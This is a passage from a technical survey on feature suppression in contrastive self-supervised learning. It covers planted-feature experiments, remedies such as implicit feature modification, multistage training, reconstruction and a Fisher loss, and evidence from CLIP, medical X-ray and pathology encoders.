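| BYOL | 91.28 | 81.09 |
| bound only, joint updates | 88.01 | 73.41 |
| SimCLR | 87.24 | 75.31 |
| Barlow Twins | 85.56 | 78.96 |

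On CIFAR-10, the minimal alternating method had higher estimated mutual information than the established methods BYOL, SimSiam and MoCo-v3 on all three estimators that Sabby and colleagues used. Its accuracy was lower than that of all three methods. On ImageNet100, its accuracy was about ten points below BYOL's, though it also used smaller batches there.

The bound can account for little of what these encoders learn. The logarithm in the second term is at least the average score of random pairs, so the bound is at most the average similarity of partners minus that of random pairs. For vectors of length one, this difference cannot exceed one, so the bound can never guarantee more than 1 nat (1.44 bits) of mutual information. However, an accuracy of 88.61% on ten equally common classes implies that the representation contains at least 2.4 bits about the class.

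Sabby and colleagues conclude that maximising mutual information is necessary to prevent collapse but not sufficient for the best performance. It is necessary only in a modest sense. An encoder needs some mutual information with its input to be useful, but their own ablation shows that a method can avoid collapse without the full bound in its loss.

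## Experiments that plant an easy feature in the data

An encoder can minimise the contrastive loss and still ignore a feature that both views contain. Testing whether ordinary training produces such encoders is hard with natural photographs, because nobody can list everything that two crops share or say how many bits each part carries. Experimenters therefore add an easily recognised feature, such as a digit, to both views of every image. They vary how much information this feature carries and use linear evaluation to check whether the encoder still represents the rest of the image.

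*Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) explains the reasoning for photographs paired with captions. The experimenters overlay a number, such as 101992, on a photograph and write the same number in its caption. They add the number after the random alterations, so no alteration can remove it. The photograph and caption still share everything they did before, so an encoder that kept all the shared information would do just as well on the original task. If an encoder's performance drops, it has lost some of the original information in favour of the number.

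Planted features can spoil non-contrastive training losses as well as InfoNCE. In an early experiment, *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) trained a network to identify the rotation of CIFAR-10 images, a task meant to require recognising objects. With added marks that gave away the direction, the network learned representations that did badly on later tasks.

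### Digits, large objects and random bits

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets in which features compete, and trained SimCLR on each.

In the first experiment, they stamped an MNIST digit at nine fixed places on every ImageNet photograph, before the usual crops and colour distortions, and varied the number of different digit images. With only a few, the digit hardly helps to tell photographs apart, but with many it comes close to identifying the photograph. As the number grew, linear-evaluation accuracy rose for digits and fell sharply for ImageNet classes. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the ImageNet labels changed little, so the digits were not hiding the objects. Changing the batch size or the depth of the projection head had almost no effect on the trade-off.

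The second dataset has two MNIST digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One digit is always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranges from 20 to 80. The table gives linear-evaluation accuracy on the small digit:

| Width of the other digit (pixels) | Trained on labels (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 (%) | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 (%) | Untrained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.1 | 97.8 | 98.7 | 16.5 |
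| 40 | 99.2 | 96.2 | 98.3 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 99.2 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 16.6 |
| 60 | 99.1 | 88.5 | 24.9 | 16.6 |
| 70 | 99.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 16.9 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 39.9 | 20.3 | 16.5 |

At a temperature of 0.2, SimCLR represents a small digit barely better than an untrained network does when a large digit is also present, while accuracy on the large digit stays at about 99%. Crowding does not explain this, because SimCLR's accuracy was still 98.9% in a related test with eight digits of equal size on the canvas. Random cropping probably contributes, because a digit 80 pixels wide appears in almost any crop, but a crop can easily miss one 20 pixels wide.

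The third dataset gives direct control over the number of bits. Chen, Luo and Li drew a random integer for each image and added it to the red, green and blue channels as extra channels, one per binary digit, with the same value at every pixel. Cropping and recolouring did not change these values, so both views carried the same integer. Each added bit raises the exact mutual information between the views, but accuracy on MNIST fell quickly after a few bits. The same happened on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 bits made the encoder ignore the picture completely. Using other contrastive losses, other batch sizes or a memory of earlier negatives did not prevent this.

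The $\log K$ ceiling helps explain why so few bits are enough. In a batch of 1,024 images, the chance that at least one other image shares a given image's 15-bit integer is about 3%, so the integer alone nearly always identifies the partner. Chen, Luo and Li also trained a network on images that contained only random bits, using just the term of the loss that spreads representations apart. This term stopped improving after a few bits, and each further bit required an exponentially larger batch. They estimate that 30 bits would need a batch of more than a billion images.

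The ceiling cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. With five planted bits, about 32 images in a batch of 1,024 share each integer, so the encoder still needs the picture to tell them apart. But accuracy began to fall after a few bits, probably also because the integer is so easy to read.

The extra bits did little harm to a variational autoencoder of the same size, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from it. But preliminary tests found suppression in BYOL, which uses no negative pairs, so removing negative pairs does not solve the problem.

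### Lower loss and worse accuracy

Robinson and colleagues tested whether a lower loss goes with a better representation when several features compete. They used Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images of simple objects in ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures, with every combination equally common. They trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings and left out colour distortion, which would have damaged the colour feature.

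Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss tended to have better accuracy on colour and worse accuracy on shape and texture. Colour is the easier feature in this dataset, since a linear classifier can already read it well from an untrained network. In seven further encoders, trained on STL-10 photographs of objects with a digit pasted over them, lower loss also went with better accuracy on the digit and worse accuracy on the object.

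The correlations come from comparing encoders trained with different settings, including different temperatures. Robinson and colleagues computed all the losses at a temperature of 0.5 to make them comparable. This favours encoders trained at that temperature, and high temperatures also favour colour. The correlations therefore do not show that training a single encoder further would make it better at colour and worse at shape, but they do mean that an engineer who picked the encoder with the lowest loss would tend to get one that was worse at shape.

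### Temperature and hard negatives

The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. A negative with similarity $s$ affects the loss in proportion to $e^{s/\tau}$. A negative with similarity 0.9 therefore counts 2.2 times as much as one with similarity 0.5 when the temperature is 0.5, and about 3,000 times as much when it is 0.05. The most similar negatives are those that the encoder's current features do not distinguish from the true partner, so a low temperature increases the pressure to find new features.

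Sampling hard negatives more often also applies this pressure. Robinson and colleagues controlled the sampling with a parameter $\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ gives more similar negatives. On Trifeature, encoders trained with a high temperature or a small $\beta$ represented colour well but shape and texture badly. With a low temperature or a large $\beta$, they represented shape and texture well but colour less well. This fits the proof that negatives sharing a feature push the encoder to drop it. An engineer can adjust the temperature or $\beta$ to choose which features the encoder represents well, but not to make it represent all of them well.

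Lowering the temperature does not always get the model to learn even the harder feature. In the two-digit experiment, the failure still occurred at a temperature of 0.05, but only once the second digit was larger. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) found that SimCLR's accuracy on shape in Trifeature rose from 44% at a temperature of 0.5 to 81% at 0.25, then fell to 66% at 0.1. They also tested images with a CIFAR-10 photograph in three channels and an unrelated MNIST digit in a fourth. Accuracy on the photograph was 10% at the two higher temperatures, no better than guessing, and only 29% at the lowest.

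### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues designed *implicit feature modification* to avoid this trade-off. It alters the representations during training to make the features the encoder already uses less helpful, and trains the encoder to find the partner both with and without the alteration.

Let $v$ be the representation of one view, $v^+$ that of its partner and $v_i^-$ those of the negatives, all of length one. Their similarities to $v$ are $s^+ = v\cdot v^+$ and $s_i = v\cdot v_i^-$. Suppose an adversary can add a separate vector $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$ to $v^+$ and to each $v_i^-$, chosen to maximise the loss. Each addition changes the similarity by $v\cdot\delta$, which lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ because $v$ has length one.

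The loss rises when the partner becomes less similar to $v$ and when the negatives become more similar. The worst change is therefore $-\varepsilon v$ for the partner and $+\varepsilon v$ for every negative. The similarities become $s^+-\varepsilon$ and $s_i+\varepsilon$. The loss divides similarities by $\tau$ to get the scores, or *logits*, that go into the softmax, so the partner's logit falls by $\varepsilon/\tau$ and each negative's rises by $\varepsilon/\tau$:

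$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i+\varepsilon)/\tau}}.$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The worst change has an exact formula, so the method doesn't have to search for it and needs only two extra lines of code.

To see what the altered vectors represent, Robinson and colleagues found the ImageNet photograph whose representation was closest to each one. For a pair of views of a car, a small shift of the partner gave a photograph of a different car with a similar pose and colour. A larger shift changed the pose and colour, and a still larger one changed the type of vehicle.

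Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the partner's term shows how the method relates to the earlier proofs:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_i e^{(s_i-s^+)/\tau}\Big).$$

This is the ordinary loss with every negative counted $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$ times. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 1.5 at a temperature of 0.5 and 55 at 0.05. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the 1 inside the logarithm becomes negligible and the factor only adds a constant, $2\varepsilon/\tau$. The altered loss then has the same minimisers as the ordinary one, including those that suppress a feature. Any benefit must come from finite batches and from the path that training takes.

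The method helped somewhat in experiments. On Trifeature, it raised accuracy on colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. On the STL-10 photographs with digits, it improved accuracy on the objects only slightly, but did not reduce accuracy on the digits. Robinson and colleagues then applied it to MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches. Accuracy on ImageNet100 rose from 80.4% to 81.1% with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, averaged over five runs, and to 80.7% with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

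Robinson and colleagues also tried medical images from a study of chronic lung disease. The share of variance that a linear model could explain in one measure of lung function rose from 0.566 to 0.615. Most other measures changed much less, and they note that not all the gains were statistically significant.

### Training in stages

In *multistage contrastive learning*, Zhang and colleagues accept that hard negatives make an encoder drop its old features, so they keep the old encoder.

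1. Train an encoder in the ordinary way.
2. Sort the training images into clusters according to their representations. If the encoder relies on colour, each cluster will contain images of similar colour.
3. Train another encoder, taking the negatives for each image only from its own cluster. Colour no longer identifies the partner, so the new encoder has to use something else.
4. Repeat, taking negatives only from images that fell into the same cluster at every earlier stage.
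5. Join the outputs of all the encoders into one long vector.

The number of stages is limited because the groups shrink. With $k$ clusters per stage, $n$ stages can produce $k^n$ groups, and each group needs enough images to fill a batch.

Zhang and colleagues compared three stages of this method with SimCLR and three remedies: implicit feature modification, a temperature schedule and feature dropout. The temperature schedule varies the temperature during training, and feature dropout alters the input images to disrupt features that the encoder already uses. They resampled CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, so that hair colour, gender and smiling were independent. The last column averages eight tasks, including some not shown.

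| Method | Shape in Trifeature (%) | Smiling in CelebA (%) | Photograph, with digit channel (%) | Digit in the extra channel (%) | Average of eight tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81 | 75 | 29 | 98 | 83 |
| Implicit feature modification | 99 | 70 | 11 | 99 | 82 |
| Temperature schedule | 93 | 65 | 9 | 99 | 77 |
| Feature dropout | 75 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 82 |
| Multistage | 100 | 79 | 87 | 99 | 93 |

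Implicit feature modification solved the shape problem but did not help when a photograph competed with a digit. Feature dropout recovered most of the information about the photograph but lost some about the digit, and only the multistage method kept both.

The multistage method's final representation joins three encoders, each trained for 200 passes through the data, while implicit feature modification and feature dropout each used one encoder trained for 200 passes. But an additional experiment suggests that the choice of negatives matters more than this extra capacity. With only two clusters per stage, the encoders relied on the digit and ignored the photograph through stage 4. The new encoder at stage 5 abruptly switched to the photograph, when the clustering could divide the data into 32 groups. The number of encoders alone does not explain this pattern, since the first few extra ones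 brought little improvement. With five clusters per stage, the third encoder already trains within up to 25 groups, which may be why three stages were enough in the main comparison.

The gains were smaller on data without a planted feature. On STL-10, the method raised MoCo-v2's accuracy by a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also used it to continue training CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, and tested the result on MMVP, a benchmark of image pairs that look different to people but have similar CLIP representations. For the larger of two CLIP models, average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on orientation and direction fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. This happened even though the combined vector still contained the original representation. The test compares similarities between whole vectors, so joining vectors can dilute a feature without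 removing it. A linear classifier could give more weight to the original representation.

### Adding reconstruction

The variational autoencoder's resistance to random bits suggests another remedy, which is to train the encoder to retain enough information to reconstruct the image. A contrastive loss can barely decrease further once the encoder can identify the partner, but a reconstruction loss sums errors across the whole image, so copying the planted feature perfectly does not reduce the error elsewhere.

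*Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) combines the contrastive and reconstruction losses. The method hides random patches of an image and trains the encoder, together with a second network called a decoder, to fill them in. Training starts with this task alone, then continues on the sum of the contrastive loss and ten times the reconstruction loss. Li and colleagues drop the decoder after training, so it doesn't make the final encoder larger or slower.

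They tested it on Colorful-Moving-MNIST, in which each image shows a handwritten digit in front of an object from STL-10:

| Method | Digit accuracy (%) | Background accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 14.9 | 47.3 |
| MoCo | 15.7 | 48.5 |
| BYOL | 15.5 | 49.0 |
| contrastive loss plus reconstruction | 88.3 | 46.5 |
| trained on both labels | 93.0 | 54.5 |
| trained on background labels only | 12.9 | 56.7 |

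Reconstruction recovered the digit but did one or two points worse on the background. The last row shows that ordinary supervised training also discards the digit when the labels do not require it. The problem is harder in self-supervised learning because nobody has specified which feature the encoder should keep.

A larger representation did not help SimCLR, whose accuracy on the digit was 16.0% with 512 coordinates and 15.8% with 1,024. Li and colleagues offer an explanation. Adding coordinates that are all zero to the best possible set of short vectors does not change the inner products between the vectors, so it does not change the loss. The gradient in the new coordinates is also zero, because it is a weighted sum of vectors that are all zero there. Training that reached this point would therefore not start using the new coordinates.

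Li and colleagues prove, under a condition on the curvature, that such a point is either a local minimum or a saddle point. A saddle point is flat, but the loss decreases in some direction away from it, so small random disturbances can push training off it. They do not establish which of the two it is, or that training ends up there. They also calculate that the best achievable loss hardly improves beyond about 200 coordinates, so an encoder that escaped would gain little.

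In their work on zero-flow encoders, Wang and colleagues compared SimCLR with a *masked autoencoder*, a purely reconstruction-based method that hides three quarters of an image's patches and learns to predict their pixels from the rest. They covered the top-left ninth of each picture with a watermark of random colours, different for every image. Because the watermark's colours are random, no other part of the image helps to predict them, and most of the remaining error depends on the picture.

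Their own method replaces the contrastive loss with a test of conditional independence. The encoder's output for the second view should contain all the information that view has about the first, so that the distribution of the first view is the same given that output as given the whole second view.

To compare two distributions, the method draws one point independently from each and finds their midpoint. It then takes the average difference, second point minus first, over all pairs with that midpoint. If the distributions are identical, every pair is as likely as the same pair in reverse order. The two orders have the same midpoint and opposite differences, so the average is zero. Wang and colleagues prove the converse, that if the average is zero at every midpoint, the distributions are identical. They train one network to estimate the average difference and the encoder to bring it to zero.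 In practice they enforce the condition only at sampled midpoints, a shortcut they acknowledge needs a better justification.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Accuracy with watermark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | SimCLR | 70.23 | 10.00 |
| STL-10 | zero-flow encoder | 49.80 | 52.21 |
| STL-10 | masked autoencoder | 55.49 | 56.14 |
| ImageNet | SimCLR | 15.28 | 0.10 |
| ImageNet | zero-flow encoder | 6.19 | 7.01 |
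| ImageNet | masked autoencoder | 8.3 | 8.1 |

With the watermark, SimCLR did no better than guessing on either dataset, a fall of 60.23 points on STL-10. The watermark barely affected the other two methods. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed images from SimCLR's representations, they recovered only the watermark. The zero-flow encoder's representations still retained the watermark, but the reconstructions also showed the rest of the picture.

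The experiment is better evidence against InfoNCE with a limited number of candidates than against exact maximisation of mutual information, whose greediness Wang and colleagues blame for SimCLR's failure. An encoder that truly maximised the mutual information between the views would keep the picture as well as the watermark, so it would also meet their criterion, which amounts to sufficiency.

The conditions were also unusually unfavourable to SimCLR. The crops kept at least 80% of each image and there was no colour distortion, so the watermark nearly always remained in both views. SimCLR and the zero-flow method shared an encoder with only three convolutional layers, trained for 5,000 steps. SimCLR's 15.28% on clean ImageNet is far below the 67.9% that Li and colleagues measured for it with standard training. Without the watermark, SimCLR was clearly the best of the three methods on both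 datasets. These results therefore give practitioners no reason to switch from SimCLR if they have good augmentations and don't suspect a shortcut.

### A Fisher criterion

A remedy from October 2026 changes how the loss measures separation. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, treat each image as a class whose members are its two views. They compute two matrices from a batch of representations. $\Sigma_W$ measures how much the two views of the same image differ, and $\Sigma_B$ measures how much the averages for different images differ. Training minimises

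$$-\log \operatorname{tr}\big((\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma_B\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse stable and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The loss is low when images differ greatly from one another along directions in which views of the same image differ little.

Wu and colleagues prove that the best encoders under this loss allow exact linear recovery of the features that random alterations disturb least, up to the number of output coordinates. The theorem assumes a clear gap between these features and the rest, and that the network can represent them. It does not ensure that they include what a later task needs. For example, a watermark that survives every alteration would be included ahead of the species shown in the image, if cropping sometimes hides the species.

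They tested the method on simulated points with 18 coordinates. The first two form a pair of C-shaped curves, one for each class, and the other 16 are random noise. Both views of a point contain nearly the same noise, so a model can use it as a shortcut to match them. In the single run they report, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 85.30% accuracy with the new loss and 58.00% with SimCLR, compared with 50% for guessing.

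The simulation favours the Fisher loss. The formulas that generate the data give the two useful coordinates variances of about 137 and 61, and each noise coordinate a variance of 5. The random alteration adds the same amount of noise to all 18 coordinates, so the useful ones have by far the highest ratio of variation between images to variation within them, which the loss rewards. The test would be harder if the nuisance had the higher ratio.

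Wu and colleagues also trained encoders on images of white blood cells and adapted them to diagnose acute promyelocytic leukaemia. On 24 new patients, the Fisher method classified 75.0% correctly and SimCLR 66.7%, a difference of two patients. Nobody planted or identified a suppressed feature in these images, so even with a larger sample, a better score would not show that the method had reduced suppression.

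### From planted features to natural ones

Experiments with planted features can identify the cause of a failure. In the two-digit experiment, the same kind of network learned the small digit from labels, and SimCLR also learned it when the other digit was small. SimCLR's failure to learn it alongside a larger digit must therefore come from competition between features during contrastive training, not from limited network capacity or missing information.

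These experiments plant unusually easy features. The random bits are identical at every pixel and exempt from all alterations, and the watermark is different for every image. Natural cues such as lighting or background vary between crops and usually identify an image less completely. Chen, Luo and Li acknowledge that their datasets are not fully realistic, and say that competing features are very hard to control in realistic ones.

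How a feature is planted can reverse the result. Robinson and colleagues combined MNIST digits with STL-10 objects and found that lower loss favoured the digit. Li and colleagues combined the same two datasets, but SimCLR learned the background and ignored the digit. The results probably differ because Robinson and colleagues pasted nine copies of the digit across each photograph, so almost every crop contained one. Whether a feature is "easy" depends on its size, its position and the random alterations, as well as on what it depicts.

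Planted features are also usually independent of the feature they compete with, whereas natural features are often correlated. Background and species are related in most wildlife photographs, so an encoder that learns only the background still captures some information about the species. Li and colleagues say this is why suppression was much milder between attributes of real faces than between digits and backgrounds.

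Colour is the clearest case of a natural feature that behaves like a planted one. When Li and colleagues left colour distortion out of the alterations on ImageNet, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 45.7%. MoCo's fell less, from 71.1% to 60.4%, and that of their own method, which adds reconstruction to MoCo's training scheme, fell from 71.0% to 65.9%. The accuracy of reconstruction alone hardly changed, but it was only about 43.5%. With all the usual alterations, adding reconstruction did not improve on MoCo. Colour distortion had already dealt with colour, so remedies like reconstruction are most useful where engineers cannot design suitable alterations.

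Most of this work also takes the dataset as given and tries to improve the loss or the choice of negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) instead varies how the training data are organised, using models that match sounds with descriptions. The intuitive remedy of adding more data with explicit captions failed, and the study identifies the structure of the collection as the factor that mattered. This comparison needs no artificial feature because the recordings and their descriptions already contain competing features.

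## Observations of models trained on natural data

Ordinary training data contain competing features even without planted digits. For example, hospitals stain tissue differently, and photographers find some species far more often than others. Most evidence about such features comes from models that have already been trained, so causes are harder to establish than in an experiment with a planted feature.

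### A preference for clusters of equal size

The objective that Bridle and colleagues studied favours equally common classes. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, showed that several modern losses have the same bias. It does little harm on ImageNet, whose classes are similar in size, but most collections are less even. Suppose 90 of 100 pet photographs show cats and 10 show dogs, while half were taken indoors and half outdoors. Sorting them by animal gives 0.47 bits of mutual information, and sorting them by background gives one bit. A network with two clusters therefore scores higher by separating indoor from outdoor photographs than by separating cats from dogs.

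The derivation uses k-means, an algorithm that divides points into groups so that each point is close to the mean of its group. It works best when the groups are of similar size. For a group $G$ of $n$ points with mean $\mu$,

$$\sum_{x\in G}\|x-\mu\|^2=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x,x'\in G}\|x-x'\|^2,$$

so a method can minimise the k-means loss by bringing pairs of points together, without computing any means. VICReg, a method without negative pairs, has a term of this form that draws views of the same image together, and another that keeps the coordinates varied and uncorrelated. Assran and colleagues prove that a simplified version of its loss becomes the k-means loss plus a penalty when the first term has much more weight. The result extends to SimCLR under conditions that make the two losses equivalent. A third method, MSN, assigns images to clusters explicitly and rewards a high entropy of the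 average assignment, much as Bridle and colleagues did.

To test the effect, Assran and colleagues trained encoders on ImageNet with two kinds of batch. Balanced batches contained 960 classes, while imbalanced ones contained eight for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Every image was equally likely to appear over the course of training, so only the mix of classes within batches differed. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from balanced to imbalanced batches. The last column is for a task that requires judging distances in simulated scenes.

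| Method | ImageNet | iNaturalist species | CIFAR-100 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −8.0 | −10.2 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −15.1 | −13.2 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −17.3 | −12.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | +0.3 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| masked autoencoder | −0.1 | +1.4 | +2.5 | 0.0 |

The first three methods became much worse at representing classes but represented distance about as well as before. Results hardly changed for the masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, and for data2vec, whose loss does not compare the images in a batch.

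Counting the possible partners for an image gives the same prediction for SimCLR. In a batch of 4,096 images from 960 classes, knowing the image's class narrows the candidates to about four. With eight classes, it leaves 512, so the encoder has to rely more on other features.

Batches with two or eight classes are an extreme test. A more natural test used iNaturalist 2018, which has about 430,000 photographs and in which some species are much more common than others. Assran and colleagues modified MSN so that its cluster sizes could follow any chosen distribution. When they used the true species frequencies instead of equal sizes, accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.1% on iNaturalist and from 59.4% to 60.3% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the distance task also rose, from 56.8% to 59.1%, so the benefit was not limited to recognising species.

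Engineers rarely know the true frequencies in unlabelled data. Replacing the preference for equal clusters with a generic power law, which favours a few large clusters and many small ones, raised accuracy on iNaturalist by only one point. When Assran and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a power law, accuracy on iNaturalist fell from 41.9% to 22.0%. On these data, the preference for equal clusters lowered accuracy by a few points, much less than a badly chosen replacement did.

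### Different images with nearly identical representations

CLIP is trained with InfoNCE to match each image in a batch to its caption, and each caption to its image. Many systems that answer questions about images use its image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes a search for pairs of images that this encoder confuses. The pairs had to have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a self-supervised model trained on images without text. Some pairs differ in the direction an animal is facing, others in the number of objects or the viewpoint.

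The resulting test, MMVP-VLM, has 15 pairs for each of nine kinds of difference. A model has to match both images in a pair with the right captions, so guessing scores 25%. People correctly answered 95.7% of the questions in a closely related set. The table also gives each model's accuracy on ImageNet without any training on ImageNet labels.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | MMVP-VLM average (%) | Orientation (%) | Colour and appearance (%) |
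|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L | 75.5 | 19.3 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| SigLIP | 82.0 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 66.7 |
| DFN | 83.4 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 |
| EVA02, 5 billion weights | 82.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 |

Recent attempts to repair the original CLIP have had mixed results. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports gains of two to three points from aligning CLIP with DINOv2. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports an average of 24.20% after briefly retraining the image encoder, against 19.01% for an earlier method, though both scores are still below chance. It attributes large gains to methods that use feedback from an image-generating model, such as *un²CLIP* (2025).

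The scores for single categories are noisy, because one pair is worth 6.7 points. For the same CLIP model, Zhang and colleagues measured 26.7% on orientation instead of 13.3%, a difference of two pairs. The test pairs were also chosen because CLIP confuses them and DINOv2 does not, so the test cannot show how often CLIP confuses ordinary images or whether DINOv2 is better overall.

An encoder can retain the difference between two images even when their embeddings are very similar. A cosine similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, which may be enough for a classifier to separate the two vectors. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives the output of the same CLIP encoder, with the encoder's weights frozen. LLaVA scored 49.6% on MMVP-VLM, and CLIP scored 20.7%. On pairs of photographs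 in which one object is to the left or right of another, LLaVA scored 93.2% and CLIP scored 1.9%.

CLIP compares captions with a single summary vector of the image, whereas LLaVA receives 576 vectors, one per image patch. When Li, Koh and Du trained a version of LLaVA that received only the summary vector, its left-right score was 8.7%, against 68.9% for a comparable version with all the patches. The encoder had therefore kept the objects' positions, but LLaVA could not recover them from the summary vector, the output that CLIP's contrastive loss acts on.

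Zhang and colleagues interpret CLIP's failures on these pairs as feature suppression, but the captions could also explain them. If captions seldom include the direction a rabbit is facing, image and caption share little information about it. Discarding the direction would then barely lower even the exact objective, as with the animal's tag that appeared in only one photograph.

### Backgrounds and written text

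Waterbirds is a test set of birds placed on backgrounds of water or land. According to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

Results on unedited photographs are harder to interpret. CounterAnimals divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set, which is meant to show unusual backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) found that CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set. They then hid groups of similar patches one at a time and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted label fell. By this measure, the background accounted for nearly the same share of errors in the easy set (6.23%) and the hard set (7.26%). Confusion between similar animals, such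 as jaguars and cheetahs, was much more common. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise reports that the gap between the two sets remains after the backgrounds are removed.

Changing an image's background can lower CLIP's accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes in front of 20 kinds of background, and CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.78 points. It fell by more than 50 points for some classes and hardly at all for others. Some of the drop may come from edits that changed the object or looked unnatural.

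*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) offers a more direct comparison for written text. The study tested whether models reached right answers for the wrong reasons, comparing ResNet-50 versions of CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins with a supervised ResNet-50. It used BiLRP, which divides the similarity between two representations among pairs of image regions. For two photographs of garbage trucks, the similarity in CLIP came from a logo in the corner, whereas in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the trucks. For photographs of fish, all three responded to the people in the picture rather than the fish.

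Kauffmann and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to distinguish types of truck and types of fish. They retested the classifiers on images in which the cue no longer helped, because every truck image had the logo and every fish photograph included people.

| Encoder | Trucks (%) | Trucks, all with logo (%) | Fish (%) | Fish, all with people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
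| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Only CLIP was sensitive to the logo, probably because text in an image often helps to identify the caption. Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text raised CLIP's accuracy on trucks with the logo to 85.0%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' reliance on people to random cropping, since a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops. Barlow Twins lost the most accuracy on fish, although it does not use InfoNCE.

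*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust than linear classifiers to spurious visual correlations, but much less robust to misleading text in images.

### X-rays and tissue slides

Kauffmann and colleagues also tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. They simulated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce, by combining two collections. One had 342 COVID-positive and 193 negative X-rays from many sources, and the other had 2,597 negative X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health.

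A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on the images from the National Institutes of Health, but was 75.2% accurate on the mixed-source collection, with a false positive rate of 40%. BiLRP traced the similarity between positive X-rays to written annotations on the images.

The false positive rate was calculated from only 25 test images, ten of which the classifier got wrong. All the positive X-rays came from one collection, so any sign of an image's origin helped to predict the label. Kauffmann and colleagues did not report results for a supervised encoder on this task, so it is unclear whether training on labels would have avoided the problem.

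The evidence from pathology covers many more encoders. Laboratories stain tissue before scanning it, and the colours vary between medical centres. Two crops of a slide share its stain, like the tint in the animal example. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tests ten encoders on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres. For each patch, it finds the 50 patches with the most similar representations. It then divides the number showing the same cancer type by the number from the same centre.

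This ratio exceeded one only for the encoder Virchow2, at 1.2. It was 0.74 for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%. When Phikon-v2's nearest neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading neighbour came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

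Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, extended the comparison to 20 encoders and gave every patch its own score. Let $a$ be the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other centres, and let $b$ be the average distance to the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same centre. The score is

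$$\frac{b-a}{b+a},$$

which is negative when the centre outweighs the biology. On the main dataset, the median score was negative for seven of the 20 encoders. The share of patches with a score of zero or below ranged from 9.2% to 99.3%.

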